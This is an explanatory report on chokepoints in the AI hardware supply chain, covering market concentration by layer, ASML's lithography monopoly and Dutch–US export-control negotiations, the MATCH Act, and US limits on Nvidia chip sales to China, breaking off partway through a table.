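# Chokepoints in the AI Supply Chain and Who Can Control AI Development

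## What a chokepoint is and how concentrated each layer of AI supply is

AI systems depend on a long chain of inputs. Refineries supply metals, toolmakers supply the machines that print circuits on silicon, factories turn the silicon into chips, and data centres run thousands of those chips. Developers use this computing power, or compute, to train models on large datasets. Each step is a layer of AI supply. Some layers have many competing suppliers, but in others one company, or the companies of one country, supply nearly everything, and whoever has authority over them can block sales.

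Trade and security officials call such a layer a chokepoint. The word once meant a strait or a mountain pass. By July 2026, according to Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy* (2026), it also covered dominance over a resource such as rare earths, a technology such as advanced AI chips, or a financial network such as the one built on the dollar. Whether refusing to sell gives anyone control over AI depends on how hard the layer is to avoid and what the refusing party hopes to achieve.

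### One accelerator, from quartz to trained model

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training or running AI models. According to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), making a semiconductor takes more than a thousand process steps, and some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

The silicon in an accelerator comes from quartz, which smelters reduce to silicon metal. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper that measures concentration at each layer, China produces 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal and 99 per cent of its primary gallium, another chip input. Five firms hold 90 per cent of the market for wafers, the thin silicon discs on which factories build chips. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, both Japanese, are major suppliers. Japanese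 companies are also important makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a wafer needs before printing. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply high-purity gases.

Nvidia, a California company, designs most AI accelerators. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share of the market at about 86 per cent. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the EDA market, and the two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American.

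Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Chipmaking involves many other steps, and *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of chip inputs, lists several less famous near-monopolies among them. Around 2021, American companies, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, had 90 per cent or more of the market for several types of tool that lay thin films on the wafer, and two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, had 96 per cent of the market for machines that coat wafers with resist.

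The most important foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication (the making of the most advanced processors) at 92 per cent. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it, with SK Hynix in the lead. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one accelerator, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of this packaging.

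Server makers build the accelerators into racks and ship the racks to data centres. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, take 63 per cent of cloud infrastructure revenue. Electricity is the scarce input here, and it has no dominant supplier. The typical wait to connect a new generator to the grid in the United States is about five years. Finally, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China rents or owns enough of this hardware to train a model.

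An American chip designer needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and, further up the supply chain, Chinese metal. No country has a leading supplier at every step.

### What makes a layer a chokepoint

A large market share alone does not make a product a chokepoint. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes three tests: the product must have few substitutes, new entrants to the market must face high barriers, and buyers must find it hard to reach the same end by other technical means.

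EUV machines pass all three tests, but many concentrated products don't. Japan had 88 per cent of the market for wafer-handling machines in Lin's data, but the barrier to entry is low because these machines are fairly simple and five other countries make them. AI models fail the substitution test for customers who only want to use one. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) note in *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute report, that customers can swap one model for another through services such as OpenRouter and AWS Bedrock. But Sim and colleagues think smaller states can't obtain the compute needed to train a frontier model.

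It is harder to say whether chip design is a chokepoint. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes it as difficult to replace because a company has to qualify its software, circuit libraries, engineering skills and factory specifications together. Lin argues that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than physical equipment. These points can both be true, since a government would struggle to keep a rival from getting copies of existing software, even if that rival would struggle to write an equivalent from scratch.

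Käseberg, a German competition official, defines a chokepoint differently, by asking whether an indispensable good comes mostly from territory that another jurisdiction controls, and whether the buyer and its long-term allies have any other source. Käseberg also asks the political question of whether that jurisdiction would really cut the supply, and whether doing so would hurt it less than its target. Dylan treats relative harm separately, as a condition of leverage, which is the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to cut its supply. A supplier can hold a perfect chokepoint and still lack leverage if cutting the supply would ruin the supplier too.

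This looseness has drawn criticism. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* traces the policy idea to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, then researchers at Georgetown University, published in 2020. A US national commission on AI took it up the following year. The Stimson essay objects that governments built policy on the idea before anyone had tested it, and that the term lacks a clear definition. Dallas (2024) argues more specifically that large American shares in EDA software and chipmaking equipment give the US power over China only if the supply chain is linear and its final product is something China must have to reach its strategic ends. Dallas thinks policymakers who infer power directly from market shares will become overconfident.

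There is also the question of what exactly a buyer stands to lose. A monopolist's usual threat is a higher price. For many inputs to AI hardware that threat is feeble, and Akimitsu shows why with a standard result from cost theory. Let C be the cost of making one chip, p the price of an input and x the quantity of it in each chip. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = p·x / C

and a small percentage rise in p raises C by θ times that percentage. Suppose an input accounts for a tenth of one per cent of a chip's cost (an invented figure). If its price doubles, the chip becomes about a tenth of one per cent dearer, and hardly anyone notices. But if x is unobtainable there is no chip at any price. The smaller an input's cost share, the more completely the danger lies in losing the supply.

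### Cutting off and listening in

Most writing on chokepoints borrows its theory from *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), which starts from how economic networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, because that is where it finds the other users, the lowest costs and the most accumulated experience. Over time, a few hubs end up with most of the links. Companies build these hubs for efficiency or market power, and governments later find other uses for them.

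A state with authority over a hub can bar others from it or punish them for using it, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub. This is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch every inmate. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, has been used for both. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

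According to Farrell and Newman, a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Together with its allies, the United States met both conditions for banking. On the internet, it could oblige American companies to hand over information but had no legal means to make them cut other countries off, so it had only the panopticon effect.

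"Weaponized Interdependence" studies finance and the internet, not chips. It mentions global supply chains in passing as a likely parallel and excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Its theory applies well to a hub like TSMC. In AI supply, the panopticon effect would presumably come from order books and cloud records, which show who is buying accelerators and who is renting enough of them to train a large model.

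Farrell and Newman argue against the older view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected interdependence to make both sides vulnerable and rival hubs to appear as others filled the gaps. AI supply gives the older view some support, since the United States is strong in chips and China is strong in metals.

### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The calculation takes each supplier's share of the market, squares it, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

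HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. In advanced packaging, TSMC's share is 0.9, which gives an index of 8,100 (0.9 squared, times 10,000). Akimitsu leaves out suppliers too small for the source to list separately, so this is a minimum. If a single rival held the remaining 10 per cent, the index would rise only to 8,200.

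Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Three firms supply high-bandwidth memory, but its score of 4,174 makes it as concentrated as a market of about 2.4 equal firms, because the leader holds roughly 57 per cent. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

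| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 firms |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 firms |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 firms |
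| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 firm |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 country |

Only the leading share is available for accelerators and leading-edge fabrication, but squaring it gives a minimum for the index. The leading firm has 86 per cent of accelerator sales, so the index for accelerators is at least 7,396. Taiwan has 92 per cent of leading-edge fabrication, so the index for that step is at least 8,464 when measured by country.

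Akimitsu, the paper's sole author, concludes that concentration rises as one moves from models back towards raw materials, and that public debate has focused on models, the least concentrated layer. The ranking is useful, but some of the figures behind it are uncertain. The figure for models comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models, so it excludes customers who buy directly from a developer. Akimitsu also uses cloud revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. He attributes the shares for accelerators and Taiwanese fabrication to a 2021 supply-chain study in the text, but describes all the chip figures as 2025 market data in a note to the table. Those two shares may have changed, and are best read as a rough indication of who dominates and by how much.

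The score also depends on how the market is defined. EUV lithography scores 10,000 because Akimitsu defines the market as a machine that only one company makes. Lin notes reports that SMIC, the Chinese foundry, developed seven-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so the relevant market for that generation of chip was wider than EUV. An index measures how a market is divided among its suppliers, but the three tests are better for judging whether buyers can avoid that market altogether.

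A subtler problem is that the table switches from firms to countries partway down, and the choice of unit can greatly change the index. For frontier models released in 2025, the index by developer was about 490, equivalent to some twenty firms with equal shares. By the developer's country, it was 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The 2026 value is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July, so a single release shifts a country's share by more than four points. A comparison within 2025 is safer. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, more than eight times the figure for firms.

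Sim and colleagues credit the United States with 40 leading models by 2025, China with 15 and Europe with three, presumably from a much more selective list. Those counts give an index of about 5,450 if Europe is treated as one unit. The two sources agree that the United States and China dominate but disagree about which leads.

Counting by country also raises the concentration of the other layers that look open. The three big cloud companies are all American, so their combined 63 per cent share gives a score of at least 3,969. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean, which raises memory to around 6,600. Lin's data gave American suppliers 96 per cent of design software, for a score of more than 9,200. Every layer in the table is well above the 1,800 threshold when counted this way. That is bad for buyers who worry about governments, but those who worry only about a company raising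 its prices or refusing to sell to them still have a fair amount of choice in models and cloud.

### What a map of company dealings adds

Market shares reveal little about who deals with whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced these relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They began with 36 developers of large models, among them OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ran Google searches on each for every month from November 2022, looking for partnerships, investments, licences and similar deals. They then used a language model to extract each relationship between two organisations from the resulting pages, more than 13,000 documents in all. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the team dropped those that seldom appeared. When the researchers checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were right in every field they examined, one had a wrong status, and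 four had sources they could no longer check.

To find chokepoints, the researchers used an algorithm to sort the network into communities whose members deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's links to members of other communities. An organisation with many such links is a bridge, and the network is sensitive to its failure. Google had the most, with 574 links, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. Among relationships that involve chips and compute, Nvidia had 165 and the next company, AMD, had 48.

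TSMC had only 27 on that list, and ASML was not in the top ten, although by the three tests both have stronger claims to be chokepoints than almost any other organisation. This is because Cen and colleagues count relationships in public documents, and a firm that sells an irreplaceable product to a handful of customers has few relationships to count. A different measure, which ranks organisations by how far upstream they are, puts TSMC first.

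Their concentration figures need the same care. The compute and hardware part of the network scores about 540 on the 10,000-point scale, far below Akimitsu's figures. The score measures shares of announced relationships, and Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably raise it. Compute is still the most concentrated part they examined, ahead of models and data, which fits Akimitsu's ranking. They also report that concentration has risen over time, but the evidence is mixed. The share of links held by the top tenth of organisations has grown, but so has the equivalent number of equal-sized organisations, which suggests that concentration has fallen.

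The larger limitation is coverage. The searches were in English and ran from San Francisco, the starting list consists of model developers, and private deals don't show up. The map is most detailed around big American laboratories and less detailed around the factories and refineries, where Akimitsu finds most of the concentration. It is good evidence of how tightly the model companies, cloud companies and Nvidia depend on one another, but much weaker evidence about the physical layers.

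### How American law applies to foreign goods

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. A country ordinarily controls exports from its own territory, but American law goes further in two ways. This affects whether the United States can meet Farrell and Newman's condition of jurisdiction, because ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix are all foreign.

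Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product normally falls outside US export controls if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent when the destination is under embargo. The Commerce Department can lower this threshold. According to Dylan, it did so in October 2023, setting the threshold at zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, so a Dutch machine with any controlled American component fell under US rules.

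The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or software, even if the goods contain nothing American. The department specifies which products, buyers and destinations the rule covers. A Taiwanese foundry that designs with American software and deposits films with American tools can hardly avoid it, so the lesser-known tools in Lin's list are much more important legally than their sales suggest.

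Controlling chips also requires a way to separate the powerful ones from the rest. US regulations use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. (The legal formula counts combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles them; manufacturers' published speeds usually include that doubling already.) Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the main limit of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules. It processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8 = 4,992). When the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. The formula leaves out memory speed, which strongly affects how useful a chip is for running models.

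### Three things "control" can mean

People who say that a country controls AI, or could, may have quite different claims in mind.

The most demanding claim about a chokepoint is that it can stop a rival from obtaining some capability at all. For that, the layer must pass all three tests for as long as the ban matters, and the government must also close every side route, including smuggling and rented access to chips abroad. A single adequate substitute would defeat the ban.

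Slowing a rival down requires less than stopping it. The rival still reaches its goal, but later, at greater cost, or with fewer chips to spare. In Goldman Sachs' *Global Institute Dialogues*, Edward Fishman, who wrote a book on chokepoints, draws a related distinction between restrictions meant to change a specific policy, which both sides expect to end once it changes, and restrictions meant to wear the other side down, which both sides expect to last. Fishman puts American technology controls on China in the second group because their purpose is to preserve an advantage. A government can therefore count such controls as a success even if Beijing never changes a policy.

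Setting terms for everyone is a different kind of power, in which the supplier keeps selling but attaches conditions that friends and rivals alike accept because they need the product. Dylan connects this with what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done". It lasts only while buyers stay dependent, which makes it hard to combine with the other two aims. A customer that loses its supply, or expects to, has a strong reason to build or find another. Some of the former American officials Dylan interviewed worried that if Washington used the foreign direct product rule too freely, allied companies would design American components out of their machines, and the rule would cover less and less.

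## Lithography machines: the Dutch monopoly and American pressure

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines and by far the largest maker of advanced DUV machines, and the Dutch government licenses its exports. Between 2022 and 2024 the United States got the Dutch to restrict more and more of ASML's sales to China, and in December 2026 Congress was considering a law that would go further, despite loud Dutch objections. This casts doubt on the idea that holding a chokepoint gives a mid-sized country power over larger ones.

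### How the machines print a circuit

A chip factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist and projects light onto it using a mask that carries the circuit pattern. The light hardens or softens the resist. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath with a corrosive chemical, strips off the remaining resist and starts again with the next pattern.

A standard formula in optics gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

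smallest feature = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The number k depends on how well the factory runs the process, and its practical minimum is about 0.28. A DUV immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres (nm) and puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. The smallest feature is then 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, and the same k gives about 11 nm. The wavelength is fourteen times shorter, but the features are only about three and a half times smaller because EUV optics gather a narrower cone of light.

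Light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm is very hard to produce. Dylan's study of the Dutch case describes a laser that fires at tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. The laser hits each droplet twice and heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which makes it give off EUV light. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components.

The light is also hard to steer. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has hundreds of layers that are only nanometres thick.

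### Why only ASML makes an EUV machine

Much of the early EUV research was American. In 1996, Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for the research, and the American chipmaker Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML formed a European consortium with the German optics company Zeiss in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later. Nikon and Canon of Japan were the obvious other candidates to build the machines, but tensions between the United States and Japan kept them out. ASML received a licence to the American technology. It then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

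Dylan estimates that a newcomer would now have to spend tens of billions of dollars on development. It would also need suppliers that have no equivalents. Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source with lasers from Trumpf, another German company. Even with a perfect copy of the hardware, a newcomer would lack the know-how of ASML's engineers, who work alongside the machines in customers' factories. The engineers can learn some jobs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, only by doing them.

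Canon has spent years on a different method, nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the wafer with a stamp. It hasn't found a way to stop such fine stamps from wearing out, and analysts don't expect the method to replace EUV at the leading edge soon.

This history gave the United States strong leverage over a Dutch product. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and gets its light sources from San Diego and some of its inspection tools from San Jose. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software, which is enough for the foreign direct product rule to apply.

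### What the older machines can still make

Most of ASML's machines are not EUV. Of the systems it sold in 2025, 48 were EUV and 279 were DUV, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). DUV immersion machines can make chips from the 40 nm generation down to the 7 nm generation, while EUV machines serve the 5 nm generation and below. (These are names for generations of manufacturing process, and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.)

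A factory gets below the 40 nm limit of a single exposure by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another on the same layer. This takes longer and spoils more chips, because each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last. A machine's alignment error, called its overlay, is therefore a good indicator of which chips it can make. Both governments came to use overlay to decide which DUV machines to control.

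A factory can push DUV machines past the 7 nm limit, further than their makers intended, if it accepts enough extra steps and ruined chips. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, mentions claims that the Chinese foundry SMIC has already made 5 nm circuits.

### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

EUV machines were under export control by 2019, and ASML has never shipped one to China. The later dispute was about DUV immersion machines.

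In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the immersion machines with Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of the machines.

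The Dutch controls followed in June 2023. They required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. But in September the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024, and Chinese customers bought what they could. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023, and its share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent.

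In October 2023, Washington extended its export controls to the next tier of machines, immersion models with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nm. It set a zero de minimis threshold, so any American content brought the NXT:1970i and 1980i under American law if they were bound for advanced chip production. In November, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, over the shipments. The Dutch government revoked licences for the 2050i and 2100i in January 2024.

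In September 2024, the Dutch adopted a licence requirement for machines in the same 1.50 to 2.4 nm range, and the American rule stopped applying to them. The Netherlands regained authority over its own exports by adopting the policy the United States had already imposed. In December 2024, a last round of American rules used the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries.

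Machines that require an export licence can still be sold to China if the licence is granted. Heise's *Lithography systems*, a report on ASML's results for the third quarter of 2025, still listed a version of the NXT:1980 among the machines that ASML could sell there.

### Whether the Netherlands had leverage

Dylan interviewed senior former Dutch and American officials who had taken part in the negotiations. Their answers supported the view that the Dutch wouldn't have acted when they did without American pressure. The Netherlands had a lot to lose, since China accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. The two governments wanted different things, so the outcome should be some evidence of which could influence the other.

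There is some evidence of Dutch influence. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American toolmakers first, Lam Research most. They also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, publicly called the controls a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs too. The Dutch then took five months to put the January deal into law and let sales continue for months after that. Even the zero threshold was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

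Interviewees credited this partly to ASML. They also mentioned Rutte's personal attention and a small group of technically able Dutch officials, who sometimes joined calls alongside the company.

Each of these points seems weaker when examined. The United States is unlikely to have imposed the October 2022 controls without expecting them to slow Chinese chip production, so they were only partly a concession. The two sides had agreed the timetable for the January deal in advance. The Dutch licences ended soon after American officials learned how many machines were being exported under them. The Dutch government seems not to have expected so many sales, which suggests that ASML drove the surge more than any Dutch strategy did.

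The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former American official called it a "pistol on the table", and several regretted not going further sooner. The Biden administration held back partly because it feared that allies would design out American parts, but mainly because it had promised to repair alliances and preferred persuasion. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

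This evidence is limited because the article previews a forthcoming paper and doesn't state how many people Dylan interviewed. The interviewees were also recalling events from several years earlier, and officials may well prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to an ally. Still, it is more plausible that the Dutch never made a threat serious enough to hold Washington back than that every American in the room forgot it.

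The Netherlands probably did have a gentler kind of influence. A U.S. administration that wants willing allies has to give them time and something to show at home, and the Dutch got both. Dozens of machines reached China in the months they gained. But this influence depended on American goodwill, so the Netherlands couldn't count on keeping it under a different president or Congress.

### Three conditions for a middle power

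Dylan concludes that a middle power, meaning a country other than the United States and China with real influence in AI supply, has leverage over a leading power only if it meets three conditions.

A country that wants leverage over the leading power must control a chokepoint which that power can't easily replace. The Netherlands only partly meets this condition. American chip designers have no substitute for EUV, because TSMC needs it to make their best accelerators. But Dutch control over EUV is incomplete, since the light source comes from California. The negotiations were also about a different product. Washington wanted to stop sales of DUV machines to China, and the Dutch could have retaliated only by withholding EUV machines from TSMC or Intel.

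Losing the chokepoint must also hurt the leading power more than the middle power. A halt in EUV deliveries would hold back the growth of AI chip production, and the American loss might well be larger in money terms, but the Dutch would suffer far more relative to the size of their economy. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and a halt would wreck its own business. Dylan describes the result as "mutually assured destruction at best". Dylan's wording of the condition doesn't specify whether the losses are absolute or relative, but a Dutch cabinet would surely consider relative losses, and by that measure the Netherlands fails the condition.

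Finally, the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for as long as the dispute lasts. The Netherlands fails this test most clearly. The United States could cut off parts for ASML's machines, then use finance or military protection as leverage. One interviewee said of such an exchange that "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out". The Netherlands might do better with the whole European Union behind it, and in 2026 it began seeking that support.

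### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026), the bill as introduced covered every DUV immersion machine bound for China. The Netherlands currently requires licences only for the more advanced immersion machines and decides applications case by case.

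The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also covered a wider range of equipment going to particular Chinese factories. It directs American diplomats to seek allied licence requirements for sales to those factories, and for servicing the machines already inside them, "with a licensing policy of denial". If allies didn't comply within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

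The bill's sponsors fairly object that American controls on chipmaking equipment are stricter than those of allied countries, which puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). The bill would also shift decisions about export controls to Congress. Administrations have so far written and relaxed these controls as they liked, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicts that controls written into a statute would be close to permanent. Allies that have learned to bargain with the White House would then have much less room to negotiate.

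Lawmakers narrowed the bill in committee, dropping a countrywide ban on one kind of etching tool, and later attached it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill text released on 8 December 2026 contained a softened version. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). As of 9 December, Congress had not yet voted, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to lobby against the restrictions.

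*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma had told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that if the bill passed, the government planned to ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

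None of this coverage includes withholding EUV machines among the Dutch responses. In June, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that he was lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). This is largely what one would expect from Dylan's account.

The bill would cost ASML less now than it would have a year earlier. China provided 33 per cent of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but ASML expects only about 20 per cent for 2026. Strong demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere has given it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China, but thought ASML could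 replace most of them with sales to other customers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, was more pessimistic and warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. If Morningstar is right, the Dutch objection is now more about who decides Dutch export policy than about money.

### What China has and what it still lacks

The ban on exporting EUV machines to China has kept them out of Chinese factories completely, which few other export controls on AI hardware can match. It works because ASML makes only a few dozen of these enormous machines a year and knows where each one goes. Without them, Chinese foundries have to make their most advanced chips with repeated DUV exposures, which costs more and wastes more. The ban has slowed China down but hasn't stopped it from making AI chips.

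China bought DUV machines freely until 2023, then in a rush, and it continued to buy the permitted models afterwards. According to TrendForce, China was ASML's largest market in the third quarter of 2025, with 42 per cent of sales. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales in 2026 would therefore affect those companies only slowly.

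Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to the same report. Cutting off servicing would therefore be a stronger form of pressure, but also a more provocative one. It would harm factories that bought their machines legally, and ASML might face legal action under Chinese rules against complying with foreign sanctions. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths ASML relies on for critical components.

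China's own lithography machines are some way behind. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked the drive to do so, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He was speaking as ASML published its results and had good reason to sound unworried about competitors. Press reports from 2025 suggest somewhat more progress. The Financial Times reported that September that SMIC was testing a Chinese-built immersion machine, and Reuters reported in December that a Shenzhen laboratory had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

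On the day ASML published those results, Dassen told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to a Reuters report cited in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Dassen also had an interest in saying so, since ASML wants to keep its Chinese customers. But the two executives' remarks are compatible. A Chinese factory that can buy and maintain ASML's immersion machines has little reason to use a worse domestic one, and a full ban would give it a reason. A usable Chinese immersion machine would then be a nearer prospect than a Chinese EUV machine. ASML needed about two decades to get from its first EUV research consortium to machines in mass production, even with help from Zeiss, Cymer and Intel.

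## AI chips: the American export ban and smuggling into China

Accelerators are much harder to track than EUV machines because Nvidia sells millions of them, a server that holds eight fits on a pallet, and several companies usually handle each server between the factory and the data centre. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, which has left Chinese developers with much less compute than they wanted. But hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China anyway, and the US government has twice reversed its policy on what Nvidia may sell there.

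### The limits and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

The first rule required a licence to export to China any chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Commerce Department would normally refuse the licence. The data-exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. The department's stated aim was to keep China from using such chips for weapons development, military decision-making and surveillance.

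Nvidia's A100 and H100 were over both thresholds. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, which had nearly the same processors but slower links between chips, so it lost little business because of the rule.

In October 2023, the department dropped the link-speed test to close this gap. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. So did smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre, which stopped Nvidia from getting around the limit by splitting one processor into several. The rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia had to stop selling the A800 and H800 in China, and designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below a second threshold of 2,400.

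The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which TPP does not measure. It was therefore a poor chip for training models but a good one for running them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

That month, the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 as well, citing the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and sales stopped. In July, during trade talks with Beijing, the department relented, but China then restricted H20 imports and sales didn't resume.

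The H200 was a much larger concession. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the department began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't. Nvidia shipped the H200s through the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

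| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
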